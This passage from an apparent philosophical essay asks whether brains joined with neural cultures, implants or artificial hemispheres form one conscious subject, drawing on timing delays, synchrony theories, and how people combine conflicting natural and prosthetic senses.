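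Kagan's group compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. Human and mouse cultures both kept the ball in play longer in the later period, whereas none of the controls improved. The controls included chips without cells and cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. Human cells did worse than the empty chips at first but slightly better than mouse cells by the end.

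The paper's title claims "sentience", which Kagan's group define as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker property than having experiences. Ordinary software can also learn to play Pong from feedback, and few people would conclude from this that it has experiences. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing work between cultures and AI, and explicitly uses "intelligence" to mean task performance, not consciousness.

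Barros and colleagues cite DishBrain for a delay of less than 10 milliseconds between a spike and the stimulation it triggers. That was fast enough for the game, in which the pulses that indicated the ball's position came at most 40 times a second, or 25 milliseconds apart. Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, has since developed it into a product called the CL-1, which *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first commercially available system of its kind. It contains about 800,000 human neurons and 64 electrodes, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). In that paper's experiments, the researchers stimulated the culture, then collected its response over a fixed period after the stimulation ended. Taking turns in this way works well for a task, but it would not keep fast rhythms in the neurons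 and the hardware in step.

Newer hardware can respond much sooner. *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI* (2026) describes a device that detects a spike and stimulates in under a millisecond, about a thousand times faster than when the signal has to travel to a separate computer and back.

### What a delay of ten milliseconds does

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the rhythm is. Engineers usually express it as a fraction of a cycle, with 360 degrees for the whole cycle:

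phase lag = 360° × frequency × delay

At 40 cycles per second (40 Hz), one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds is 0.4 of a cycle, or 144 degrees of phase. At 10 Hz, a cycle lasts 100 milliseconds and the same delay is 36 degrees.

| One-way delay | 1 Hz (lobster's stomach) | 6 Hz (theta) | 10 Hz (alpha) | 20 Hz (beta) | 40 Hz (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.4° | 2° | 4° | 7° | 14° |
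| 10 ms | 4° | 22° | 36° | 72° | 144° |
| 20 ms | 7° | 43° | 72° | 144° | 288° |

Suppose an artificial hemisphere and a living one both oscillate at 40 Hz and reach their peaks together. A signal that leaves one at its peak arrives at the other 144 degrees later, when activity there is near its lowest. Engineers could delay the signal by another 15 milliseconds so that it arrived at the next peak, but it would then be a full cycle out of date.

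A constant delay doesn't prevent synchrony, because the timing relation stays the same. Irregular delays do more harm. If the delays vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the consistency of the phase on arrival is

R = exp(−(2π × frequency × σ)² / 2)

where 1 means perfectly consistent and 0 means random. With a σ of 5 milliseconds, R is about 0.95 at 10 Hz but only 0.45 at 40 Hz. An interface that was always 10 milliseconds late might therefore work better than one that was 5 milliseconds late on average but less regular.

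Living brains have delays too, because a signal takes time to travel along a nerve fibre. Yet in 1991 Andreas Engel and colleagues found that neurons in the left and right visual cortex of cats could fire in step with almost no lag, and that cutting the corpus callosum abolished this. A relay can produce such timing. In 2008 Raul Vicente and colleagues showed in simulations that if two groups of neurons both exchange signals with a third group between them, the outer two can settle into step with each other despite the delays. The relay's signals take equally long to reach both groups, so they push both at the same moment. If one path took 5 milliseconds and the other 8, the groups would tend to be 3 milliseconds apart, or 43 degrees at 40 Hz, and an engineer could correct this by slowing the shorter path. The relay doesn't make information travel any faster, so a change on one side still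 takes time to affect the other.

Prediction can help compensate for the delay between recording brain activity and responding to it. Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, used recordings from two monkeys whose neurons had been made sensitive to light. Their model takes the last 20 milliseconds of activity and predicts the next 164, including the effect of light pulses that begin 20 milliseconds into that period. A controller can then choose a pulse to suit the brain's predicted state when the pulse arrives. Bryan and colleagues chose the 20-millisecond delay as a reasonable worst case and cite other systems with delays of 7.5 milliseconds or 3 to 5. The predictions were accurate on the recorded data, and each took less than 0.2 milliseconds to compute, but the group tested the controller only in simulation.

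Prediction can make up for a delay only if brain activity is predictable that far ahead. If the delay is longer, Bryan and colleagues say, a device that responds to brain activity may do no better than one that doesn't. An artificial hemisphere could therefore keep perfect time with a living one during a regular rhythm, which is easy to predict, but still respond late to a sudden noise.

### Does one experience need one rhythm?

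The best-known reason to think that timing matters for unity comes from vision. When someone looks at a red square and a green circle, different neurons respond to red, green, squares and circles, so the brain needs some way to link each colour to the right shape. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that neurons responding to the same object fire within a few milliseconds of each other, while those responding to different objects fire at different times. Wolf Singer and his colleagues later found synchronised activity at around 40 Hz in the visual cortex of cats, and Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that such rhythms might be the basis of visual awareness.

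The evidence since then has been mixed at best. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) showed monkeys two overlapping sets of moving stripes that looked either like one patterned surface or like two surfaces sliding over each other. Neurons in a motion-processing area were no more synchronised when the stripes looked like a single surface. Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon had already objected in 1999 that synchrony could only label features as belonging together, and that some other process would have to work out which ones do.

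Even if the theory is true, it doesn't explain the unity of a whole experience. A person sees the red square and the green circle together, but according to the theory, the neurons for the square must fire out of step with the neurons for the circle. If two things had to be in step to belong to one experience, nobody could see two objects at once. So a visual chip that couldn't match the timing of living cortex might make someone see a shape in the wrong colour, but that wouldn't show that they had two separate experiences.

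Pascal Fries's theory of communication through coherence, proposed in 2005, holds that synchrony affects how well groups of neurons communicate. Each group becomes more and less excitable in a regular cycle, and a signal has most effect if it arrives when the receiving group is excitable. Two groups can therefore communicate well only if their rhythms keep a suitable phase relation. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes gamma, beta and theta rhythms as supporting coordination between brain regions in memory, attention and movement. On Fries's theory, an artificial hemisphere whose signals arrived at the wrong phase would have less influence on the living one, however many channels joined them.

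Supratim Ray and John Maunsell raised a difficulty in 2010 when they found that the frequency of gamma rhythms in monkeys' visual cortex depends on the contrast of what the monkey sees, so neighbouring patches of cortex often have different frequencies. Rhythms at 40 Hz and 45 Hz drift apart by a whole cycle every 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a stable relation between them. Marius Schneider and colleagues argued in 2021 that coherence may be a result of communication rather than its cause, because a region that receives rhythmic signals from another will show that rhythm in its own recordings. Fries's theory is in any case about how well signals get through, so poor timing would reduce access unity. It would threaten phenomenal unity only if the two kinds of unity occur together.

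Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler make the strongest claim. In their resonance theory (2019), all matter has some very simple form of consciousness, and small conscious things combine into a larger one when they resonate together, or oscillate in step. They think that a shared rhythm greatly increases the speed and amount of information that the parts exchange, and that in mammals the relevant rhythms are probably a combination of gamma, beta and theta. If they are right, an artificial hemisphere or a chip could be part of the same conscious subject as the living tissue, whatever it was made of, but only if it joined in the tissue's rhythms.

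Not much evidence supports the idea that experience depends on these rhythms. Dora Hermes and colleagues (2015) recorded directly from the visual cortex of patients and found strong gamma rhythms when the patients viewed striped patterns, but not when they viewed many other images, which they presumably saw just as well. Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014) found that gamma activity accompanied seeing a shape only when people needed the shape for a task. Hunt and Schooler could answer that slower rhythms supported experience in these cases. That would make the theory harder to refute, but it would also make timing less of a problem for hybrids, since a delay of 10 milliseconds hardly disturbs a theta rhythm.

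Scans of split-brain patients showed that their hemispheres had lost most of their synchrony. If Yair Pinto is right that such patients are still single subjects, unity can survive that loss. But the scans track slow changes in blood flow, so they couldn't show whether some faster rhythm still linked the hemispheres through the brainstem.

### When things happen and when they seem to

Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that experiences don't have to happen at the same time to seem simultaneous. They distinguished when a brain processes something from when that thing seems to occur. A letter can describe yesterday's lunch before yesterday's breakfast, and the reader still understands that breakfast came first. Similarly, a brain could represent one event as earlier than another without processing it earlier.

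Dennett and Kinsbourne's main example is an illusion. An experimenter flashes a red spot and then, a fraction of a second later, a green spot beside it. People see one spot that moves across and changes colour halfway. The brain has no information about the green spot until the second flash, so it can't produce the experience of the change at the moment the change seems to occur. They concluded that there is no single place in the brain where contents arrive and become conscious, and so no exact moment when each one becomes conscious.

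An electronic part could lag without making a person's experience seem disjointed. The living brain already combines signals that take different times to arrive, such as a touch on the nose and a touch on the toe, and people with a cochlear implant in one ear may have a timing mismatch between their ears. A chip could also label each signal with the time of the event. But if the delay lasted seconds, the person would have to act before the late signals arrived, and the labels would not let those signals affect what she had already done.

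Dennett and Kinsbourne compare a brain to the British Empire at the end of the War of 1812. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after negotiators signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't reached them. Different officials learned of the treaty on different days, so it would be pointless to ask exactly when the Empire learned of it. The comparison explains how the timing of a unified system can be vague, but it doesn't show that a system as slow as the Empire could have an experience.

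Andy Clark thinks speed matters. He is well known for arguing that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind, but in 2009 he argued that consciousness probably stays inside the head.

1. Conscious experience probably depends on very fast, precisely timed interactions between groups of neurons, such as synchronised gamma activity.
2. Whatever lies outside the nervous system affects it through the senses and muscles, which are too slow to preserve such precise timing.
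3. So things outside the head can help a person think, but they are probably not part of what produces the person's experience.

A person takes about 200 milliseconds to respond to something they see, which is eight cycles at 40 Hz, so a notebook can't take part in a rhythm that fast. An implant could, because it bypasses the senses and muscles. One that responded within a millisecond would be at most 14 degrees behind a 40 Hz rhythm, so Clark's argument gives no reason to exclude it. The argument also starts from the premise that consciousness requires gamma synchrony, and the evidence for that is weak.

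Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) tests whether neurons need to be connected to produce an experience. A man's friends keep his brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain, they keep the halves apart and supply each with the signals it would have received from the other. They go on dividing it until every neuron has its own bath and signal supply, far away from the rest. Each neuron still fires exactly as it would have in the man's head. If the man still has his experiences, it is hard to see why the neurons must fire in the right order, or why they must be his. Neurons in other people's heads also fire in many patterns, and some collection of them would probably match the firing behind any given experience.

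Most readers of Zuboff's case will conclude that something went wrong before the end. The most likely point is when the friends replaced the real signals between the halves with artificial ones that merely matched them. From then on, nothing that happened in one half affected the other, and even perfect synchronisation would not restore the connection. The case suggests that causal influence matters more than timing, although timing may affect how much influence one part has on another.

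We can also keep the causal connections and stretch the time. Suppose half of a fully electronic brain were on Earth and the other half were ten minutes away by radio. If engineers slowed both halves down 60,000 times, each 25-millisecond cycle would last 25 minutes, and the ten-minute delay would again be 144 degrees of the cycle. Every internal relation would be the same as in a brain with a delay of 10 milliseconds, so a functionalist would have no obvious reason to say that the slow brain was less unified. Living tissue can't be slowed this way, because chemical reactions in neurons run at their own pace. In a hybrid, nearly all the adjustment has to be made in the electronics.

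### Synchrony between people

Different people's brains can also synchronise. Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* describes a study in which two people lay in scanners 130 miles apart and took turns telling a story. Preliminary results suggested that activity in some regions, particularly the parietal cortex, was more closely correlated when pairs told a joint story than when each person told their own. Thalia Wheatley, who led the study, says that people in conversation create "a single überbrain that isn't reducible to the sum of its parts".

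Such correlations may arise because both people hear and see the same things, but experiments on bats suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Michael Yartsev and Wujie Zhang found strong correlations between the brains of fruit bats that were flying and resting in the same room. The correlations disappeared when the bats were in separate but identical rooms, even if the researchers played them the calls of other bats. So being together mattered, perhaps because the bats influenced each other, or perhaps just because bats in one room tend to rest and become active at the same times.

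Nobody thinks that the storytellers became one subject. Each could keep a thought private and had to wait to hear what the other would say. They had two experiences of the story, linked by language, like James's twelve men if they had been allowed to talk. If "überbrain" means only that a pair can produce a story neither would have produced alone, the term is reasonable, but it also applies to any group that creates something together in this way.

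A resonance theorist could object that these correlations aren't resonance in the relevant sense. Scanners measure changes in blood flow over seconds, and although the bats' fast brain activity rose and fell in strength together, its individual cycles needn't have lined up. But suppose two strangers in different cities watched lights that flickered in step at 40 Hz. Such lights produce a 40 Hz response in the visual cortex, so the strangers' brain rhythms would have a stable phase relation, cycle by cycle, without either brain affecting the other. No one would expect their experiences to merge.

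Hunt and Schooler would presumably say that the strangers don't exchange information, and that a shared rhythm matters because it makes that exchange possible. This seems right, but it implies that synchrony is at most a means to unity. Seeing both halves of a brain oscillate at 40 Hz would tell us little about whether an artificial hemisphere belonged to the person's subject of experience. To find out, we would need to interrupt one half and see how much changed in the other.

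Too much synchrony can be harmful even within a single brain, because parts that all do the same thing at once can pass little information to one another. In an absence seizure, large parts of both hemispheres fire together about three times a second, and the person stares and stops responding. In deep sleep, neurons across the cortex fall silent and become active again together. In Le Masson's hybrid circuit, the onset of a strong rhythm also stopped information from getting through.

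### Parts that run at very different speeds

A modern chip can carry out millions of steps in the time a living neuron takes to fire once, but the two can still work together. Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, explain that a model neuron has to run in the same time regime as the living cell it is connected to. Their software measures the living cell's rhythm and rescales the model to match. They then search for settings at which the interval between the first spike of the living neuron and the first spike of the model grows in proportion to the length of the cycle. If the living cell slows down, the model fires proportionally later. The two never fire at the same moment, but their order and relative timing stay the same.

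Living circuits don't always run at the same speed either. *Coordination of fast and slow rhythmic neuronal circuits*, by Bartos, Manor and colleagues, describes two circuits in a crab that affect each other although one cycles about every second and the other about every ten seconds. The human brain also combines fast and slow rhythms. If a hybrid's electronic part ran ten times faster than the tissue around it, the difference in speed would be about the same as in the crab.

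If an artificial hemisphere perceived and decided a thousand times faster than the living one, it could consider a problem, revise its answer several times and reach a conclusion between one signal from the living side and the next. The living hemisphere would receive only the conclusion. On global workspace theory, the brief intermediate results would probably never reach the living hemisphere's processes, so the person wouldn't be conscious of them. If the fast hemisphere broadcast them internally, there might be a second subject. Integrated information theory also gives a reason to expect two subjects. On this theory, consciousness depends on the set of elements and the timescale at which a system is most integrated, and each hemisphere might be most integrated at a different timescale.

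If both hemispheres belonged to one subject, it would be hard to say which of its experiences were had together. Suppose the living hemisphere supports an experience of a chord that lasts 300 milliseconds, while the electronic one supports 300 separate experiences of a millisecond each. The chord seems to be experienced together with both the first and the last of these, but the first and last are not experienced together, which looks like partial unity. Bayne and Chalmers could reply that their thesis is about the experiences a subject has at one time, and that in any one millisecond the subject has the experience of the chord and just one of the brief experiences. But an experience of a chord may need longer than a millisecond to exist. "At one time" would then have to mean a period long enough for the living hemisphere, and that period would contain hundreds of the electronic one's brief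 experiences.

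## What is perceived when natural and artificial senses disagree?

An artificial part can be perfectly synchronized with living tissue and still carry information that conflicts with the tissue's. Many people have a cochlear implant in one ear and some natural hearing in the other, and a few have both electronic and natural sight. Their perceptions when the natural and artificial signals don't match give some idea of what conflict inside a hybrid might be like.

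### Two kinds of sight at once

PRIMA is a retinal chip for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. It is two millimetres wide, has 378 pixels and covers about seven degrees of the visual field. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the picture to the chip in near-infrared light, which the eye can't normally see. The lenses are transparent, so the person can still use their natural vision around the picture.

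Palanker, Le Mer and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients*, tested three of the first five people to receive the chip. Of the other two, one had died of an unrelated cause, and one had moved during surgery, which left the chip in the wrong layer of the eye, where it produced only a blur. In each trial, a green bar appeared on a screen, where the patient could see it only with natural vision. A second bar appeared only in the glasses and looked white. Each bar had one of four orientations, and the patient had to report both. Over 48 pairs, half of them with the eye without the implant covered, two patients made no mistakes. The third was right 96 per cent of the time with the implanted eye alone and 92 per cent with both eyes open, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

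The patients saw both bars, and neither kind of vision suppressed the other. But each pair stayed in view for up to 20 seconds, long enough to attend to one bar and then the other. Palanker and colleagues asked about orientation and colour, but did not report measuring whether the bars seemed to lie in the right places relative to each other. Asking patients to line up the bars would test that, and the task would be harder to do by looking at one bar at a time.

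In a larger trial, Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, gave the chip to 38 people in five European countries. Of the 32 they could test after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. Natural vision was no worse on average, and 27 people were using the chip at home to read letters, numbers or words. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most of which happened in the first two months and soon resolved. Answers to a questionnaire about everyday life did not change. The trial had no control group, and the company that funds PRIMA analysed the data, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance or encouragement alone.

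Much of the gain depends on a zoom that puts the two kinds of vision in conflict. The glasses can enlarge the picture on the chip up to twelve times but leave everything around it at its natural size. At a zoom of four, the chip's seven degrees hold less than two degrees of the real scene. A letter then looks four times too big for the table its page is lying on, and a ring of the scene around the letter is missing from both kinds of vision until the person moves. Patients still read this way, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they notice the mismatch in size or whether it bothers them.

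The electronic part of the view also looks different. According to *Visual Neurorestoration* (2025), people with retinal implants commonly say that the sensations feel artificial, and they have to learn what they mean. This is no reason to think the sensations belong to somebody else, because a person can find a new sensation strange only if they are the one having it.

### Averaging two estimates

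The letter and the table at least lie in different parts of the view. Conflict is more direct when two senses give different estimates of a single quantity. If both estimates are subject to random error, the most precise way to combine them is an average in which each counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation, σ):

weight₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

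combined σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose someone feels the length of a box with a living hand, and an implant supplies a second estimate from sensors on a glove. Touch gives 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the implant gives 14 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 cm, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 cm.

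The weighted average of touch and the implant is slightly more precise than touch alone, so even a poor implant helps if its errors are random and unrelated to those of touch. If the implant always reads 4 cm too long, the average has a typical error of about 1.2 cm, compared with 1 cm for the hand alone, so the person would do better to ignore the implant.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed in 2002 that people come close to this formula when they judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch. In the same year, James Hillis and colleagues found that people keep the separate estimates when one comes from sight and the other from touch, but lose them when both come from sight. In the second case, people see only one length, and neither original estimate remains in their experience to conflict with the other. An implant that fed into a natural sense might therefore be wrong without the person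 sensing a disagreement.

### Monkeys with an invented sense

The formula might apply only to senses that evolved together. *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes, 2015) tested whether monkeys would also combine vision with an electrical signal that didn't imitate any natural sensation.

Two macaques had to reach for targets they couldn't see. A field of moving dots on a screen indicated the direction and distance from hand to target, and the researchers could make it less reliable by having fewer of the dots move together. Eight electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch carried the same information. Dadarlat (2014), in *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses*, explains the code. Each electrode had an arbitrary direction of its own, and it delivered pulses at a rate of

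rate = (f₀ / 2) × (1 + cos(electrode's direction − target's direction))

where f₀ increased with distance. The electrode whose direction matched the target's was the most active, and the opposite one was silent.

The monkeys practised with both signals over tens of thousands of trials while the dots became less reliable. Eventually they could reach the target using the stimulation alone, about as well as they could using only the dots when 15 to 25 per cent of them moved together. With both signals at around that level of reliability, they moved faster and straighter than with either one alone. The spread in their initial directions was also about what the formula predicts, at least at the reliability levels used in training. One monkey increased the weight it gave to vision from about zero to about one as the dots became more reliable. The other made similar errors with both signals, so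 it was impossible to tell from its reaches which signal it was relying on.

In those tests the two signals agreed. For her thesis, Dadarlat made them disagree in one monkey by rotating the directions assigned to the electrodes by 45 degrees, while the dots still indicated the true target. The table shows her results converted to degrees. Positive errors are toward the rotated signal, and standard deviations are in brackets.

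| Signal available | Before the rotation | Just after | After 850 trials with both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 1° (24°) | −2° (29°) | −8° (37°) |
| Stimulation | 4° (27°) | 40° (23°) | 28° (21°) |
| Both | 4° (28°) | 28° (30°) | 16° (24°) |

With both signals available, the monkey's reaches fell on average between the two directions, at about the angle the formula predicts. This average can't show whether the monkey perceived a compromise or alternated between two perceptions. Fusion should have reduced the spread of the reaches to about 18 degrees, but it was 30. If the monkey had followed the dots on about a third of the trials and the stimulation on the rest, the average would have been much the same and the spread would have been about 31 degrees. However, the reaches were already too variable for fusion before the rotation, so the extra spread is weak evidence of switching.

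The monkey also adapted, and by the end of the 850 trials its reaches with stimulation alone had moved 28 per cent of the way back towards the direction that vision had indicated. About 300 more trials with the rotated stimulation alone produced no further change.

It is hard to know what the stimulation felt like. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes it as becoming a usable cue after training rather than reproducing a natural sensation. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (2013) mentions rats that had learned to respond when their whiskers moved. At first they also responded to brain stimulation, but they soon learned to tell the two apart. Risso (2022) cites studies in which people who had lost an arm combined artificial touch with vision about as well as the formula allows. People can at least describe what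 they feel, but good performance alone isn't evidence of experience, as with the neurons that played Pong.

### When the gap is too wide

The formula averages the estimates however far apart they are. If the implant had indicated 40 cm for the box, the result would have been 16 cm, still with a standard deviation of 0.89, which would be a confident estimate of a length that neither source supports. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of someone crossing a street who hears a motor and sees a car on the far side. Combining the two helps to locate the noise if it comes from that car, but could be dangerous if it comes from another car that the person hasn't seen.

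So the person first has to judge whether the signals have one source. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed a model of this judgement, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(one source) = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂)

Here p is how likely a common source seemed beforehand, L₁ is the likelihood of these two readings if they came from one source, and L₂ is their likelihood if they came from two. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* describes the final step, in which the person's estimate mixes the fused value with the value from one sense alone, according to how probable a common source is.

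The next table applies the model to the box, assuming that p is 0.5 and that all object lengths up to 30 cm are equally likely. Touch gives 10 cm throughout.

| Implant's estimate | Probability of one object | Fused estimate | Final estimate of what the hand is touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 84% | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 12 cm | 78% | 10.4 cm | 10.3 cm |
| 14 cm | 52% | 10.8 cm | 10.4 cm |
| 16 cm | 13% | 11.2 cm | 10.2 cm |
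| 18 cm | 1% | 11.6 cm | 10.0 cm |

The implant pulls the final estimate furthest when it disagrees moderately with the natural sense. When they disagree by 18 cm, the implant has almost no effect, and the person would probably feel that the hand and the glove were touching different things. Sight and sound interact in roughly the same way. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) reports that a visible event pulls the apparent position of a nearby sound towards it, and that the pull weakens gradually as the two move apart.

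*Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration* reports that p stays stable for a given person doing a given task, and that people with a higher p combine their senses more. So if two patients with identical implants received identical signals, one might perceive a single object while the other perceived two.

Sometimes perception follows only one source. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy because sight is usually much better than hearing at locating things. The averaging formula allows for this. If the implant's standard deviation were 10 cm, touch would have 99 per cent of the weight and the person would feel a 10 cm box.

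When each eye is shown a different picture in the same place, the pictures compete, an effect called binocular rivalry. If an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, most people see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, with patches of both in between. Something similar might happen if a retinal chip in one eye and natural vision in the other showed different things in the same part of the view, although neither PRIMA study was designed to test for it.

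Rivalry is a poor sign of separate subjects, because it occurs only where the signals interact. In 1996 Ilona Kovács and colleagues cut up two pictures and gave each eye a patchwork of both. People often saw one whole picture and then the other, which meant combining pieces from both eyes, so they can't simply have been switching between one eye's view and the other's. And if each picture had a separate viewer, neither viewer would have any reason to lose sight of their own picture, just as two people who look at different pictures see them steadily.

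### One hearing ear and one implant

The best record of living with a mismatch comes from people who have a cochlear implant in one ear and hear acoustically with the other. Pieper, Hamze and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Fitting Cochlear Implants Bimodally and to the Single-Sided Deaf*, explain why the two ears differ. The inner ear is arranged by pitch, and the electrodes often don't reach far enough in to stimulate the places for low notes. The implant therefore sends each band of sound to a place that naturally responds to a higher pitch, on average about an octave higher. The timing can differ too. Sound takes 1 to 8 milliseconds to pass through a natural inner ear, depending on pitch. Some implants take about 12 milliseconds, while others come close to the natural delay. A hearing aid in the other ear adds 2 to 10 milliseconds to that ear's delay.

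If the signals from the two ears are similar enough, the person hears one sound; otherwise, they may hear two, one at each ear. Pieper and colleagues point out that this affects which questions an audiologist can sensibly ask. Someone who hears one sound can't say which ear is louder, because the sound has a single loudness. If they hear two, they can compare the loudness, but can't say whether "the" sound is in the middle. The signals can also fuse only partially, and fusion can vary from one sound to the next.

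Timing affects whether people hear one pitch or two. In *Binaural pitch fusion in cochlear implant users is broader and narrower*, Oh and Reiss (2026) played different tones to the two ears of 14 implant users, seven of whom had acoustic hearing in one ear. When the tones grew louder and softer together, people fused them over a wider range of pitches, often twice as wide. When the changes didn't match, the range was narrower than with steady tones. This matches the causal inference model's prediction, since sounds that rise and fall together usually have the same source.

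Fusing sounds from the two ears doesn't always help the listener. According to *Binaural Pitch Fusion*, people with normal hearing fuse tones only if they are within about 0.1 to 0.2 octaves of each other, but some people with impaired hearing fuse tones three or four octaves apart and hear something like an average. These listeners sometimes understand speech less well with two ears than with one. Pierre, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Binaural fusion and mis-identification of spatially separated concurrent vowels*, found that implant users often fused two vowels from different places and heard a single vowel that nobody had spoken, even when the voices differed greatly in pitch.

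Adaptation resolves some mismatches but not others. The pitch people hear from each electrode seems to shift within months towards the pitch the implant assigns to it. Locating a sound also depends on brainstem circuits that compare when it reaches each ear, and these circuits seem to be fixed in adults. Even in good conditions, people with one implant and one normal ear need a difference in arrival time about 20 times larger than other listeners do. When they point to where a sound came from, they are typically off by about 30 degrees, much like people with one good ear and no implant. Listeners with the implant may hear a sound with no clear direction rather than a conflict.

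Others clearly notice a difference between their ears. Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, note that people with one normal ear often compare the implant with it and are disappointed. They may then use the implant less, which slows their adaptation. Tóth's group asked 12 patients to match pitches between their ears and adjusted the implants accordingly. *Pitch Matching in Cochlear Implant Users With Single-Sided Deafness* warns that such matches are difficult to make and vary widely. They may also be misleading in experienced users, because the pitches can come to match while the electrodes remain in the wrong place.

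### Conflicting contents and divided subjects

Someone who hears a friend's voice twice, at a different pitch in each ear, has two conflicting auditory experiences but is still one listener, who can report the mismatch. It would be a mistake to count subjects by counting the objects that seem to be present or the conflicting versions of an object.

A contradictory experience doesn't have to involve two subjects either. If you stare at a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards, yet also seem to stay where they are. The usual explanation is that neurons sensitive to downward motion have become less responsive, while whatever registers position is working normally. Tim Crane argued in 1988 that this experience has contradictory content. Nobody has suggested that it requires two subjects. If living vision can represent the same rock as moving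 and as still within one experience, a living sense and an artificial one could presumably conflict within one experience too.

A critic might deny that the waterfall illusion is a real contradiction. Motion and position are different properties, and perhaps the rocks look as if they are moving without looking as if they are changing place. The critic could also claim that one subject never experiences a strict contradiction, because perception always resolves the conflict. In rivalry, the subject sees the two pictures at different times, and in causal inference, the brain assigns the two lengths to different objects. On this view, a strict contradiction that persisted in a hybrid would be evidence of two subjects. This claim is hard to rule out, but it would be just as hard to use, because an experimenter would have to show that both contents were about the same property of the same thing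 and were conscious at the same moment. None of the patients or animals described here meets that standard.

Agreement between the senses is also a poor test of unity, since two spectators at a football match agree about nearly everything they see and are still two people. A better test is whether anyone can notice a disagreement. A patient who reports that the box feels like 10 cm through the hand and 14 cm through the implant can compare both contents, which is a form of access unity. The split-brain patient DDC could see shapes on both sides of a screen but couldn't tell whether they matched, which casts more doubt on unity than any complaint about a mismatch. Such a complaint, like any other successful comparison, still doesn't prove that there is a single subject.

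Some philosophers think that conflict can divide a subject, at least when it involves beliefs. Carol Rovane, for example, links being one person to a commitment to making one's beliefs and decisions fit together. Perception does not require the same consistency, since two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. A lasting conflict over what to believe or do would therefore be a more serious threat to a subject's unity than a conflict over how things look.

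In every case so far, the conflict may be between two inputs to one living brain. All the averaging, switching, adapting and experiencing could take place in living tissue beyond the electrodes.

An artificial hemisphere would differ because it would form its own estimate. Suppose the living hemisphere estimates the box at 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the electronic one at 14 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If they exchange these estimates perfectly and both apply the formula, both arrive at 10.8 cm. If the link instead adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm to each estimate it carries, each hemisphere should give less weight to the estimate it receives. On average, the living one would then settle on about 10.4 cm and the electronic one on about 12.2 cm. Neither would have made a mistake, but they would keep disagreeing as long as the link was noisy.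 If both estimates were conscious, the figures would be the same whether there was one subject with a conflicted sense of the box or two subjects who each had a consistent one.

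## Who decides when a brain and its implant favour different actions?

Someone who feels a box as 10 cm long with a hand and 14 cm long with an implant can go on feeling both lengths, but to pick the box up they have to open their hand by one amount. They could open it by the average, but averaging two actions doesn't always work. A person who reaches halfway between an apple on the left of a tree and one on the right gets neither. So if two parts of a hybrid favour different actions, usually only one of those actions can be carried out.

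### Hands that work against each other

Even without an implant, a living brain can produce conflicting actions. Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons who operated on Roger Sperry's split-brain patients, first heard of this from a physiotherapist who had seen a man button his shirt with one hand while the other hand followed, undoing the buttons. Neurologists call this intermanual conflict. Andrew Akelaitis had described it in the 1940s in some of the first people to have the corpus callosum cut. Bogen later wrote that nearly all of his patients with a complete cut showed some of it soon after surgery. It usually fades within weeks or months, though a few patients have lived with it for years.

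When a right-handed patient's hands work against each other, the left hand usually gets the blame, but that account comes from the hemisphere that can talk. The right hemisphere, if it has a view, may see the right hand as the one interfering, for example by buttoning a shirt that the left hand is trying to take off.

A stroke or a degenerative disease can cause something similar. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala introduced the name "anarchic hand" for a hand that makes purposeful movements its owner doesn't want. One of his patients watched in dismay at dinner as her left hand picked up fish bones and put them in her mouth. Patients like her know that the hand is theirs but deny that they are moving it. The condition is rare. After a stroke it often improves within months, but it tends to get worse if the cause is a degenerative disease.

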